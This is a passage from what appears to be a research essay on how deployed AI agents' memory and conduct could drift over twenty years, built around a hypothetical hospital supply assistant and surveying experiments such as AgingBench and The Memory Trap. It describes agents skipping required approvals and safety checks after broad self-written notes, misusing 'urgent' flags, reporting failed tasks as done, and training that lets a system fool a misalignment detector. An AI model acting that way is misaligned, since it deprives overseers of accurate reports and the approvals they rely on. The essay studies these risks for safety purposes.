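Ignoring noise for now, suppose alignment is 1.00 and bias is 0. A nudge lowers alignment, and the detector's reading, to 0.98. Training then raises alignment and bias by 0.01 each, because they contribute equally to the reading. Alignment is now 0.99, bias is 0.01, and the reading is back at 1.00. After fifty such nudges, alignment is 0.50 and the detector still reads 1.00. Noise makes this worse, because every false alarm also trains the system to raise the bias.

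All of this assumes that a system can fool the detector without harming its own performance. Clymer and colleagues point out that a detector may rely on internal representations that the system also needs for its work, so distorting them would make the system worse at tasks such as writing code. When they added a penalty for bias, alignment no longer fell to zero, and a high enough penalty kept the system aligned.

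*Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (2025) has a similar decay in one line:

*dρ*/*dt* ≈ −*γ* ‖*dθ*/*dt*‖.

Here *ρ* is how well an agent's internal measure of success matches its true score, *θ* is the agent's parameters and *γ* is a positive constant. The match therefore worsens in proportion to how much training changes the agent. The paper offers this relationship as a heuristic, so it restates the worry and is not independent evidence for it. The paper proposes refreshing the measure periodically with new human data or stronger checkers. A precaution that takes less effort, and follows from the four-number model, is to keep at least one test out of training and never use it to choose between versions.

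### Why its authors doubt the hypothesis

Clymer and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is probably false, at least for current agents. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had no training in honesty or harmlessness, which should make it a good candidate for coherent misalignment, yet its written reasoning appears mostly benign. Clymer and colleagues also trained two aligned models on neutral instruction-following data and tested whether the models would then take illegal steps to gain power or preserve themselves. Llama 3 70B hardly changed. In GPT-4o mini, misalignment rose and then fell, which isn't what the hypothesis predicts, and they call the results inconclusive. Experiments on goal drift show agents breaking their instructions more often over time, but in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) this happened under deliberate pressure in a particular direction, not through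 random drift.

They leave the possibility open for more capable systems, which may be better at hiding misalignment and may be modified many more times. That seems a correct reading of the evidence they cite, but it leaves out the hospital's more ordinary problem.

The hypothesis is about catastrophic misalignment that a system conceals. An assistant that gradually stops consulting the pharmacist doesn't need to conceal anything if nobody checks. It would still count as undetectable in the population model.

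### Hanson's argument that old systems become rigid

Robin Hanson predicts a different kind of decline, in which an old system can no longer change when it should. His argument in *Why Does Software Rot?* depends on distinguishing content, which people can add or alter without changing the rest of a system, from architecture, which is everything else.

1. A system that adapts to its circumstances accumulates content fitted to its architecture.
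2. The more content an architecture supports, the harder it is to change the architecture.
3. Sooner or later, new circumstances call for a different architecture.
4. Therefore, people eventually have to start again from scratch.

Hanson wrote this in reply to the computer scientist Daniel Lemire, whose *Would an artificial intelligence “grow old”?* (2015) had objected that the most heavily modified software is often the most flexible. Linus Torvalds wrote Linux for one type of personal computer, and after contributions from more than 14,000 programmers it runs much of the internet. Lemire credits this partly to modularity. If a phone's sound fails, the fault is probably in a sound driver of a few thousand lines, and nobody has to understand the other 20 million. Lemire also proposed a test. If modification causes ageing, someone should be able to measure a program's "software age", and intensively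 developed programs should age faster than neglected ones.

Hanson answers that systems like these last because their core architecture happens to suit a stable problem. That may be true, but it could explain away any old program that still works well. It would be a prediction only if someone said in advance which architectures suit their problems. Hanson's better evidence is that programmers start new systems from scratch so often that young programmers' taste for fresh code can't explain it. The two disagree mainly about how often a job outgrows the structure built for it.

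Most of the assistant's notes are content in Hanson's sense. Its architecture would include the way it files those notes and the permissions and supplier systems that depend on the filing. Suppose it has filed everything by ward since 2026, and in 2038 the hospital reorganises around medical conditions. Tens of thousands of notes now refer to units that don't exist. A language model could refile them far more cheaply than a team of clerks, which weakens Hanson's argument, but refiling means rewriting them, which risks the loss and distortion described above. If the hospital left the notes alone, an auditor who compared the assistant's conduct in 2046 with its conduct in 2026 might find no drift, even though the assistant had become much less useful.

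### Conclusions an agent draws about its own goals

An agent could also change because it thinks about what it is doing. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay from 2026, gives an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent in long service will meet cases where its goals conflict or its instructions give no answer.
2. To resolve them, it will sometimes reason about what its goals are for.
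3. Its memory carries the conclusions into later sessions.
4. Therefore, its effective goals can change without anyone editing its instructions.

One form this might take is value systematisation, the AI researcher Richard Ngo's term for coming to treat one's existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader value. For example, a person might start from common-sense morality and become a utilitarian who cares mainly about total welfare. The hospital's assistant has orders to prevent shortages, limit costs and obtain approvals. It might conclude that all three exist to serve patients, and write that down. That principle, though it sounds harmless, would give the assistant a reason to skip an approval whenever a patient is waiting.

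Seth Herd, in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, describes how an agent's behaviour could drift without any change in its values. An agent whose values concern how to treat people might come to believe that some animals or AI systems count as people, and the same values would then apply very differently. In the hospital, the rule might be to mark an order "urgent" if a delay could harm a patient. If the assistant learns of a few cases where late glove deliveries led to infections, it may start to mark every glove order urgent. An auditor who checked only the instructions would miss this change, because the rule would still be exactly as the managers wrote it.

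How much an agent would question its higher-level goals is disputed. The 2026 essay acknowledges that several other researchers disagree with its account of what would trigger the process. An agent can ask whether a particular subgoal is worth pursuing without asking why it should follow instructions at all. Herd's evidence is mostly anecdotal, such as reports of chatbots that claim to be self-aware and to want to survive, and Herd had not looked into them closely. Herd suggests testing the idea in text-based virtual environments, which would not require very competent agents.

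Even if the argument is correct, the drift may not continue steadily for twenty years. Herd thinks reflection could lead to "value crystallization", in which an agent's beliefs and values become coherent and then stop changing. The result could be good or bad and would be hard to forecast. An assistant whose values crystallized in this way might change a lot in its first few years and very little afterwards.

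### Memories shared between copies

Suppose the vendor lets the assistants at 200 hospitals read and write to a shared memory. One assistant notes that orders marked "urgent" get quick approval. Others read the note, try the trick, and add notes confirming that it works. The habit dies out if each note leads, on average, to fewer than one new note before somebody deletes it. If each leads to more than one, the habit spreads, even if no agent wants to spread it.

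The 2026 essay also reports Alex Mallen's argument that an agent that wants long-term influence has a reason to pass its values on to later copies, so those values should spread more than others. This explains how such values would multiply once some copy had them, but it doesn't show that any copy would acquire them. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* expects the danger to grow as AI systems become more capable and companies let them keep more information while in use.

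*Interactive Alignment* (2026) studies selection among agents in a simplified model economy. Selfish mutants that gave fewer resources to humans rapidly took over populations of simple altruists. The same could happen among the hospitals' assistants only if successful ones became more common at the expense of others. That doesn't happen when each hospital keeps its own assistant, but it could if the vendor started every new assistant with the memories of whichever existing one had the lowest costs.

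Sharing also helps with repairs, since deleting a bad note from a common store removes it for all 200 hospitals. According to the 2026 essay, all these risks are far more severe when updates are opaque and can move a system arbitrarily far from the version its developers tested.

### What exact copying can and cannot hold fixed

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) make the most developed case for stability in *AGI and Lock-in*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, and argue that such AI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue the same goals for millions of years.

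The argument starts with storage. Digital data consist of discrete symbols, so a copy can be exact, and a computer can find errors by comparing copies. Suppose there are three copies of a fact, each with an independent chance *q* of becoming corrupted in a night, and every morning software restores all three to the majority version. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies fail on the same night, which has probability

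3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³.

For *q* = 0.001 this is about 3 in a million. Over 7,300 nights the fact has a 98% chance of surviving intact, compared with 0.07% for a single copy. More copies improve the odds, and keeping them in different places protects against fires and floods.

This answers only part of the compounding argument. Majority voting needs independent errors, and three copies of one language model condensing the same notes may well drop the same detail, much as NELL's components agreed about cookies. Voting also needs a right answer that stays the same from one night to the next, but a store that learns is supposed to change overnight. In the earlier notation, error correction ensures that the saved state *z* is exactly the state the update rule produced, but not that the update was a good one. A hospital could hold *z* fixed forever, but then the assistant would never learn that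 a supplier had gone out of business.

*AGI and Lock-in* states that error correction does not protect against unpredictable changes that come from processing data correctly, so it proposes other safeguards. An institution could restart an unchanged early version of a system to judge difficult cases, have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, or give several copies slightly different information and take a majority vote. Given such options, the paper considers it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift that it wanted to.

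In the hospital example, the assistant proposes in 2046 to substitute a drug that came onto the market in 2041, and the hospital restarts the 2026 snapshot to ask whether this is acceptable. The snapshot has no information about the drug, so someone has to brief it. The 2046 assistant has the most information, but if its judgement has drifted, its briefing may be slanted. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest briefing several copies differently and presenting the arguments in different orders, since a verdict that depends on the order is suspect. This would expose some slanted briefings, but it would not reveal a fact that every briefing left out.

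Their argument also concerns what is feasible for a well-resourced institution that has solved the alignment problem well enough for its purposes. Such an institution could even stop investigating ideas that might unsettle its values, if necessary. A hospital, by contrast, can't stop medical progress, and it may not be able to run the 2026 model once the vendor has withdrawn it.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a reason to distrust AI systems that check other AI systems. It argues that alignment errors build up as agents train more and more on other agents' output, as if on a "photocopier of a photocopier". The comparison fits a chain in which the assistant of 2030 approves its 2031 successor, which then approves the next one. A snapshot from 2026 wouldn't accumulate errors this way, because every restart goes back to the original, but it would keep whatever faults it had in 2026,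 and all its copies would share them.

### Weeding out, and the example of people

Clymer and colleagues offer another reason for optimism. In their population model, selection favours stable agents even if nobody set out to select for stability.

This assumes that there are many systems to select from and that replacements inherit the tendency to drift. A single hospital has one assistant, though its vendor has many. But if drift comes from the notes each assistant has accumulated, choosing a better model may not remove it. Selection also takes time. After one year, developers can have removed only the systems that visibly drifted within that year. In the simulation, the typical time to drift grew roughly in proportion to the length of the selection, which suggests that selecting for twenty years of stability would take about twenty years.

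The other reason is that many people hardly drift. The essay's evidence is that one of its authors has friends who have kept roughly the same values for many years, in some cases for over a decade. This is an anecdote, but it shows that a mind can keep learning for a long time without its values changing much. It doesn't show whether language-model agents are minds of that sort. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list several causes of change in human values, including ageing, hunger, social pressure and new arguments. An agent has no body to age or starve, but users can pressure it and it encounters new arguments every day. The 2026 essay on continual learning gives examples of work changing people for the worse, such as employees who bill by the hour and become less honest about how they spend their time.

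### Observations that would separate the two camps

Much of the disagreement is about whether anything pulls a changing system back towards its standard. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a model by Lam and colleagues in which behaviour spreads out at random, like ink in water, unless something actively restrains it. Their simulated agents diverged significantly after about 1,000 interactions, though the survey treats this figure only as an order of magnitude.

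A simple version shows what the restraint does. Let *d* be the system's distance from its standard, and let every session add a random change after a fraction *k* of the existing distance has disappeared:

*d*ₙ₊₁ = (1 − *k*) *d*ₙ + random change.

If *k*, the strength of the pull back, is zero, the typical distance grows with the square root of the number of sessions, and after 7,305 sessions it is 85 times the size of one session's change. If *k* is just 0.01, the distance levels off at about 7 times that size. Corrections by managers, regular resets or a well-established character could all provide this pull.

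The competing accounts therefore imply different drift curves. The table starts with a change of size 1 after 200 sessions, the length of AgingBench's longest timelines, and extrapolates it to twenty years of daily sessions.

| Source of the change | How it grows | Size after 7,305 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes with a pull of *k* = 0.01 | Levels off | 1 |
| Drift in a population from which developers remove fast drifters | Logarithm | 1.7 |
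| Random changes with no pull | Square root | 6 |
| Steady pressure in one direction | Straight line | 37 |

A single measurement after 200 sessions is compatible with every row. Measurements at several widely spaced dates could start to rule some out, but a system with more than one stable pattern of behaviour might level off for years and then shift.

Other observations would test particular arguments. Engineers could start several copies from one snapshot and give them different experience. Steadily diverging conduct would count against a strong pull, while conduct that stayed similar as the copies' notes diverged would support one. To test Hanson's view, they could give the same new policy to an assistant with ten years of notes and to one with an empty store, and record how long each took to follow it reliably. To test the argument about the decaying detector, they could compare its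 readings with a test kept out of training and see whether the gap widened. Clymer and colleagues' scenario also implies that each correction works a little less well than the one before. A hospital could check this using only a list of the faults it had corrected, with the dates of each correction and recurrence.

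## Experiments on growing memories: facts lost, confused and out of date

Researchers have to repeat the same measurement at several dates to tell these drift curves apart. In AgingBench, Zhu and colleagues do this for memory by asking an agent the same questions at up to ten points in a simulated history and counting how many it still answers correctly. Unless the researchers deliberately swap the model, its weights stay fixed, so any decline comes from the memory store and how the agent uses it.

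### Four ways a memory can age

Zhu and colleagues call this decline ageing and divide it into four mechanisms. In the hospital they might look like this:

- Compression: software condenses a month of notes on a glove supplier into one paragraph and leaves out the account number, which nobody had needed yet.
- Interference: the account number is still in the store, but so are those of forty other suppliers, and a search brings up the wrong one.
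- Revision: the hospital changed suppliers in March, and in June the assistant still orders from the old one.
- Maintenance: engineers install a new model, which drops facts from the notes that the old model had always kept.

Growth of the history alone makes compression and interference worse, while revision and maintenance problems follow an event, such as a new supplier or a new model. Fixing one problem can make another worse. If the hospital never condenses its notes, it avoids compression but increases interference, because there are more wrong answers that each search could return.

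### How AgingBench works

A program generates each history by inserting facts into ordinary conversations from one of six scenarios: a researcher's papers, a person's budget and diet, a project manager's decisions, a developer's code, a personal notebook, or a mixture of travel, shopping and e-mail. In one history, the user mentions in session 1 that their library membership number is 46912. An uncle's number comes up in session 14, a cousin's in session 61, and ten other people's at various points up to session 196. At every checkpoint, the agent has to give the user's own number.

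Because the program planted the right answer, a fixed rule can score each reply without a language model as judge. Zhu and colleagues also checked the questions. A strong model that read the entire history answered 99% of them correctly, and a review found 3.7% to be ambiguous or otherwise flawed, too few to explain losses of 30 or 40 percentage points.

The ten memory systems belong to three families. Naive retrieval and a more elaborate system, HippoRAG 2, keep the original text and search it. Three systems show the model their whole memory each time: a notebook that the model edits, a summary that it rewrites after every session, and a "consolidating" memory, which keeps the latest session word for word and merges older ones into a summary. The other five, including Mem0 and MemoryOS, use a model to turn conversations into short items, which the agent searches.

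The main runs have 50 sessions, or about 122,000 tokens, and state all the unchanging facts in the first eight. Zhu and colleagues packed the competing material of 200 sessions into these 50, which makes the test harder than its length suggests. Other runs have 200 sessions and test the effect of increasing particular kinds of difficulty.

### What the memories lost

The table shows four of the ten systems, each with an older model (GPT-4o mini) and a newer one (GPT-6 Luna). Every figure measures a loss, so lower is better. Compression is the share of facts missing from memory at session 50. Interference is the fall in accuracy between sessions 8 and 50 on facts still in memory. Revision is the share of changed items for which the agent gave a version other than the current one. Maintenance is the extra share of stored facts lost after a change of model at session 30, compared with a run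 without the change.

| Memory system | Model | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive retrieval | GPT-4o mini | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Naive retrieval | GPT-6 Luna | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| MemoryOS | GPT-4o mini | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| MemoryOS | GPT-6 Luna | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| Self-managed notebook | GPT-4o mini | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.50 | −0.21 |
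| Self-managed notebook | GPT-6 Luna | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Consolidating memory | GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Consolidating memory | GPT-6 Luna | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.04 | −0.01 |

Naive retrieval keeps the raw history, so it can't lose a stored fact. Its accuracy on unchanged facts still fell by 0.37 with both models, from 0.95 to 0.58 with GPT-4o mini and from 0.99 to 0.62 with GPT-6 Luna, because other people's library numbers increasingly displaced the right passage in the search results. The size of the fall varied a lot between histories, with a standard deviation of 0.19 for GPT-4o mini and 0.15 for GPT-6 Luna.

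The consolidating memory showed nearly the opposite pattern. It lost 88% of the facts with GPT-4o mini and 97% with GPT-6 Luna, but it rarely gave an outdated value for something that had changed. Its interference score with GPT-6 Luna means little, since only about four of the 144 facts tested were still in memory to be confused. The heavy losses also depend on the researchers' decision to limit the summary to 2% of the word count of the text it replaced, a limit that a hospital could raise.

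In two runs that Zhu and colleagues followed closely, the chance of losing a particular fact changed sharply from one session to the next, and in one run many facts were lost together. The earlier multiplication argument assumed steady, independent losses. A user had said once, in session 4, that they were loyal to a cosmetics brand called VelvetEssence. In the summary that GPT-6 Luna kept rewriting, the line about the brand moved from 40% of the way through the text at session 8 to 93% at session 30. Between sessions 31 and 35 every rewrite exceeded its word limit, the software cut the excess from the end, and the line disappeared. GPT-4o mini's notebook lost the brand when a single update after session 24 deleted 86 notes and left five.

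No system was best on all four measures, as Zhu and colleagues emphasise, but the best results were better than that suggests. With Claude Haiku 5.5, the self-managed notebook lost 0.01 on compression, 0.03 on interference, 0.04 on revision and nothing on maintenance. SimpleMem, one of the systems that store short items, did about as well. So heavy memory loss within 50 sessions is avoidable with current models, at least on questions of this kind.

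### Why a stronger model helps some memories and not others

Zhu and colleagues argue that a stronger model fixes errors only in the stages it performs. In naive retrieval, the model writes a search query and reads the results, but a separate index decides which passages come back. If that index returns the cousin's library number instead of the user's, a stronger model still lacks the number it needs. This is why accuracy at session 50 rose only from 0.58 with GPT-4o mini to 0.62 with GPT-6 Luna.

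With the notebook, the model also decides what to write, change and delete, and the same upgrade raised accuracy from 0.19 to 0.87. Accuracy rose even more, from 0.08 to 0.94, when the model had the full history and no memory system, because it then only had to read. Accuracy with the consolidating memory stayed near zero for every model because none could fit enough into the permitted space.

The same principle explains the effects of replacing a model. When GPT-6 Luna took over a notebook from GPT-4o mini, the notebook kept 21 percentage points more of its stored facts than it would have under the old model. The reverse swap lowered retention by 18 points. But a newer model can also lose more. Running alone, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 30% of the facts in its consolidating memory, while the newer Haiku 5.5 lost 88%. Replacing Haiku 4.5 with Haiku 5.5 at session 30 therefore lost a further 64%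 of the stored facts. A hospital that upgrades its assistant's model every year should test how the new model rewrites the existing notes before letting it edit the only copy. The test should cover rules as well as facts, because compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter summary, can drop either.

Questions about how often something had changed remained difficult even with a better model or the full history. In the 200-session runs, GPT-6 Luna had the complete record of a user's changes of coworking space and similar details. When a detail had 30 versions, the model gave the current one 83% of the time but the correct number of versions only 6% of the time. With six versions, it counted correctly 92% of the time. The hospital assistant's ordering software should therefore keep a running count of changes of glove supplier for auditors, since the model may not be able to work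 it out from the notes.

### Why most failed replies still look complete

The model relies on memory for particular names and numbers, but it can write an equally fluent reply around a wrong one. A search of the memory also nearly always returns something, and when many notes are similar, the wrong result will look plausible. At session 12, the agent whose notebook contained VelvetEssence began to name a neighbour's favourite brand, MoonAura. The right brand was still in the notes, but the model had recorded it as a "store".

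In the main test, the agent is told to reply with only a name or number, which discourages it from admitting that it doesn't know. Zhu and colleagues therefore also tried requests that depend on a remembered fact, such as drafting an e-mail to the user's current nutritionist. The agent was less accurate on these than on direct questions. It asked the user for the missing information in only a minority of the failures. In the rest, it wrote a well-formed draft but left a blank placeholder for the name, omitted the name or used somebody else's.

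Reading the assistant's e-mails would therefore be a poor way for the hospital to find memory faults. A manager would have no reason to question a polite, correctly formatted order to last year's supplier. Someone has to compare a sample of orders with facts kept outside the assistant.

### Locating the fault by subtraction

Knowing that an answer is wrong doesn't tell an engineer whether to repair the notes, the search or the model. Zhu and colleagues narrow it down by asking the same questions under three conditions:

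1. The agent uses its own notes and its own retrieval. Call its accuracy *A*₁.
2. It uses its own notes, but whatever it searches for, the software hands it every stored item relevant to the answer. This is perfect retrieval, with accuracy *A*₂.
3. The software hands it the relevant passages of the original conversation, so neither the notes nor the search can be at fault. This is perfect context, with accuracy *A*₃.

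In the second and third conditions the agent also gets the competing facts, without being told which is right. The differences between the conditions estimate how much each stage contributes:

retrieval error = *A*₂ − *A*₁

writing error = *A*₃ − *A*₂

use error = 1 − *A*₃

The three error rates add up to 1 − *A*₁, the total share of wrong answers. Suppose two hospitals, Northside and Southside, each have an assistant that answers 60% of questions correctly.

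| | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
| Own notes and retrieval | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Perfect retrieval | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Perfect context | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Retrieval error | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Writing error | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Use error | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Northside should improve its search, because the assistant's notes usually contain the answer. Even the best search software available would gain Southside only five percentage points, because its notes are missing what the assistant needs. A new model that only read the notes would not help either hospital much.

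Real systems can differ in this way. Zhu and colleagues asked agents with seven memory systems which bank a user's budgeting app worked with. The answer was ZephyrBank, but six agents named StarlingBank, which worked with an app belonging to someone called Alex. Perfect retrieval corrected the answer for naive retrieval, LightMem and MemoryOS, but only the original conversation corrected it for Mem0, the summary and the consolidating memory. Mem0 had stored "It integrates with a banking service known as StarlingBank" without recording what "it" was.

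Zhu and colleagues treat the method's results as pointing to a likely stage, not as proof of a single cause. One limit is that perfect context is unrealistically tidy. At session 50, the agent using Mem0 made almost no errors of use when given only the relevant passages (0.02), but more when the researchers mixed those passages into what it had actually retrieved (0.20). The subtraction also describes a whole set of questions, so finding the memory behind one order takes a causal test on that order. A hospital could apply the method to its own assistant only if it had kept the original conversations and knew the right answers to some questions about them.

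### When old notes are worse than no notes

In AgingBench a faulty memory usually fails to help, but *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) showed that it can also do harm. *TEPA* compared several rules for keeping notes, using a simulated agent that had to choose a way of using a tool. The way that worked changed without notice. Once the conditions had fully reversed, the agent succeeded 21.0% of the time with an append-only memory, which adds notes but never withdraws any, and 30.9% of the time with no memory. In a second version, where the agent ran operations on real files, the figures were 20.3% and 29.8%.

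The reason is easy to express in symbols. Let *ξ* be the chance that the agent retrieves the outdated note, *η* the chance that it then follows it, and *b* the benefit it gets from notes that are still correct. The memory does more harm than good when

*ξη* > *b*.

If the agent retrieves the old note in 80% of its attempts and follows it in 90% of those, the note causes 72% of all attempts to fail. The agent's other notes would rarely be useful enough to make up for that.

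An agent whose memory keeps only the latest successful method also succeeded 21.0% of the time. After the change, the old method fails, so the agent has no new success to record and the old entry stays. The hospital's assistant could get stuck the same way if it noted which supplier last delivered on time and kept ordering from that supplier after it closed.

Zhou and colleagues' own system, which succeeded 95% of the time, withdraws a note when evidence turns against it but keeps it in an archive, where an auditor could still find it. For each note it counts confirmations *s* and contradictions *f*, and calculates

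*q* = (*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2).

The system withdraws a note if *q* falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. Over twenty years this rule would be far too slow on its own, because a note with 1,000 confirmations would need 2,335 contradictions before it was withdrawn. A system that old therefore needs its second rule, which withdraws a note once its recent success rate drops below 34%.

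A fixed program, rather than a language model, chose the actions in these experiments. The experiments show the effects of the rules for keeping notes, but a language model might notice that a note is out of date and ignore it. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving six language models tasks in a simulated calendar, task list and mail service, and changing one detail between an earlier task and a later one without telling the models. In one case the calendar renamed the field for participants from "attendees" to "guests". It still accepted requests with the old name, but stored the event without any participants.

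When the documentation didn't explain what the numbers in a request meant, agents without experience succeeded 63% of the time. Experience of the current version raised this to 100%, and experience of the other version lowered it to 23%. With full documentation, inexperienced agents succeeded in 88–100% of tasks, depending on the kind of change, but agents with outdated experience still managed only 26–49%. Experienced agents had mostly stopped checking, with at most 6% looking anything up before acting, whether or not their experience was still valid. In 347 of the 348 failed runs with full documentation, the agent reported that it had done the task.

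These failure rates come from a hard case, because Xu and colleagues designed the services to accept outdated requests without an error message. A supplier's website that rejected the order would alert the assistant. Still, the result shows that language models don't reliably avoid errors caused by old notes, and the problem grew with the number of earlier tasks. Announcing the update barely helped. Making agents check the result after each action helped, but more than doubled the number of calls to the model. When Xu and colleagues wrote the agent's history themselves and included one checking step, agents copied the check too, and most of the harm disappeared. The hospital might therefore benefit from notes that record how the assistant verified an order as well as how it placed one.

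Deleting or overwriting old notes can also do harm. In *AMBER* (2026), an agent browsing the web did better with append-only memory than with a memory that it overwrote at each step. With the overwritten memory, the website's error message was still there four steps later in only 4.5% of runs, and agents repeated rejected actions more often (1.95 times per error, against 1.29). *StaleBench* (2026) tested a memory in which a model reviews the five most similar stored facts whenever a new one arrives, and keeps, rewrites or deletes each. The model deleted facts about unrelated people and organisations, and for 13.3% of the facts tested, no version appeared in the search results afterwards. Archiving a note instead of deleting it avoids permanent loss, but the assistant will still lack the information if the note was withdrawn from use by mistake.

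### Agents that run without resets

Most tests of agents start every task afresh, whereas the hospital's assistant would carry its files, notes and mistakes from one task to the next. Voss (2026), in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*, describes a 2026 study of this difference, *No Reset*, by Romain Froger and colleagues. They turned two established tests into continuous sequences of tasks: GAIA2, which tests general assistants, and SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of programming problems. Agents that did well on separate tasks became noticeably less reliable when earlier context, files and errors stayed in place. Voss doesn't give the size of the decline, so it's hard to compare with the losses in AgingBench. Froger and colleagues also trained agents on sequences of tasks, which made them more reliable, and the improvement carried over to new kinds of task.

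Other comparisons found clear benefits from continuity. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) tested five agents on series of related research tasks, with and without resets. After a quarter of the available time, the agents that kept their earlier state led by an average of 24.0 points. By the deadline the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only two of the five were still ahead. Experience mostly gave them a faster or better start. Most of these comparisons rest on a single pair of runs, so the small difference at the end could easily be chance.

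The effect of a reset may depend on the condition of what it removes. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analyses, clearing the agent's working environment partway through helped in tasks where the agent had been doing badly and hurt where it had been doing well. Some of this pattern would appear even if resets had no effect, because the researchers sorted tasks by the agent's score without a reset, and tasks with unusually low scores tend to improve on any second attempt. The agents also took 4.3 fewer steps per request late in a task than early in it. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that experienced agents check less, though the later work may have needed less exploration.

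Where the experience is kept also matters. *Continual-ARC* (2026), which tests whether agents get better at recurring tasks, tried running each agent in one unbroken conversation. The agents improved, but only because the earlier attempts were still in the conversation, and every compaction or restart erased the gains. A supply assistant that seemed to learn well in a trial of a few weeks might lose what it had learned the first time someone restarted it.

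### How far these results reach

At one session a day, AgingBench's longest histories cover less than seven months. Newer tests of changing environments can be even shorter. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) covers 18 environments, but its series on backup and recovery has 16 tasks and its series on carbon credits has 32. AgingBench's histories are also artificial, and many reuse the same background conversations, so they are not fully independent. Most of the questions have a name or a number as the answer, so an assistant could answer them all correctly and still have become careless about approvals.

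Questions asked at the end of a long history also can't show how well an agent recovers from a change. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends asking matched questions before and after the change to measure how long the agent would take to notice it, how long it would keep making the old mistake, and what else it would get wrong as a result of the correction. AgingBench's agents did not learn by changing their weights, so its results can't show whether a system that did would forget or confuse things at a similar rate. The training by Froger and colleagues did change the weights, but Voss's article gives no measure of what those agents forgot or confused.

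Some designs that did well at 50 sessions would meet new limits over twenty years. The notebook that dropped to five notes after session 24 had 126 by session 50, growing by almost five notes a session. At that rate it would hold about 34,000 notes after twenty years (7,305 sessions), and the model has to read all of them every time. AgingBench's summaries are capped at 4,000 words, and the summary of a history of average length would reach that cap after about 109 sessions. After twenty years, those 4,000 words would have to summarize roughly 13 million, so the summary would be 0.03% of the original's length instead of 2%.

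How accuracy changes beyond 200 sessions is unknown. With GPT-4o mini, naive retrieval's accuracy fell from 0.95 at session 8 to 0.58 at session 50. A straight line through those two points reaches zero at about session 116, and a logarithmic curve reaches zero at about session 880. Neither is a sensible forecast for the hospital, because the fall depends on how many competing facts the researchers inserted, and a real hospital would produce such facts at its own rate.

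Cost is probably not the main obstacle to a longer test. Zhu and colleagues recorded model-call costs of $1 to $18 for a set of eighteen 50-session histories, depending on the memory system and the GPT model. If cost grew in proportion to length, eighteen histories of 7,305 sessions would cost between about $150 and $2,600. The real figure would be higher, because longer memories take more reading and the recorded costs exclude calls whose results had already been saved. However, AgingBench currently has only enough background conversations for about 240 sessions.

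## Experiments on conduct: goals, safety and judgement as experience accumulates

An assistant's conduct could change even if its memory stays accurate. For example, it might remember every supplier's account number but have stopped asking the pharmacist. To detect such changes, researchers give an agent some experience, set it a task on which the right behaviour doesn't depend on that experience, and compare its conduct with that of the same model without the experience. In most of these experiments the model's weights stay fixed, so any difference comes from text the model reads, such as its notes, its records of past cases or a summary of the conversation.

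### Permissions that outlive their occasion

The hospital's note that ward 6 may order gloves without sign-off made sense during the outbreak of 2029. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested how agents come to write such notes and how they use them later. An agent carried out one of 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an out-of-date to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent finished the job and wrote itself a note. In a fresh session, the researchers gave it the note and a simulated task with much higher stakes, in which it had good reason to ask the user or run a check before acting.

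Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped the necessary check in less than 1% of runs. With notes, Sonnet skipped it in 66% to 81% of runs and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task. The agents had written their notes during coding chores, but the notes increased skipping about as much in everyday tasks as in coding.

Liang and colleagues distinguish mistakes in writing a note from mistakes in applying it. Let sc(*H*) be the situations in which the original exchange *H* justifies an action, and sc(*m*) the situations that the note *m* covers as written. A note is too broad if sc(*m*) includes anything outside sc(*H*). In the hospital, sc(*H*) is ward 6's glove orders during the outbreak, while sc(*m*) is ward 6's glove orders in any year. An assistant that skips sign-off for gloves in 2046 is following a note that is too broad. If it also skips sign-off for masks,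 it is misapplying the note, which covers only gloves.

Both mistakes occurred. A model judged 93% of 599 notes to be broader than what the user had said. But agents that received the full transcript of the chore instead of a note still skipped checks in 10% to 60% of runs, even though the transcript showed exactly what the user had permitted. Keeping original conversations would reduce the problem but not remove it. The notes judged broadest did not consistently cause the most unsafe actions, so an auditor can't rely on reading the notes and has to test what the assistant does with them.

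In this experiment, some notes changed the agent's effective goals without any edit to its instructions, which the theoretical arguments had only predicted. When a user said "you should prioritize speed here", only 32 of 575 notes tied the request to the current task, and most of the others recorded speed as a lasting goal.

The main weakness is that the software loaded the relevant memory automatically, whereas an assistant with thousands of notes might never retrieve it. But at ten notes a day, the hospital's assistant would write about 73,000 over twenty years. If one in a thousand was an overbroad permission, it would have 73 of them, any of which it might retrieve.

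### Moods and habits that affect unrelated work

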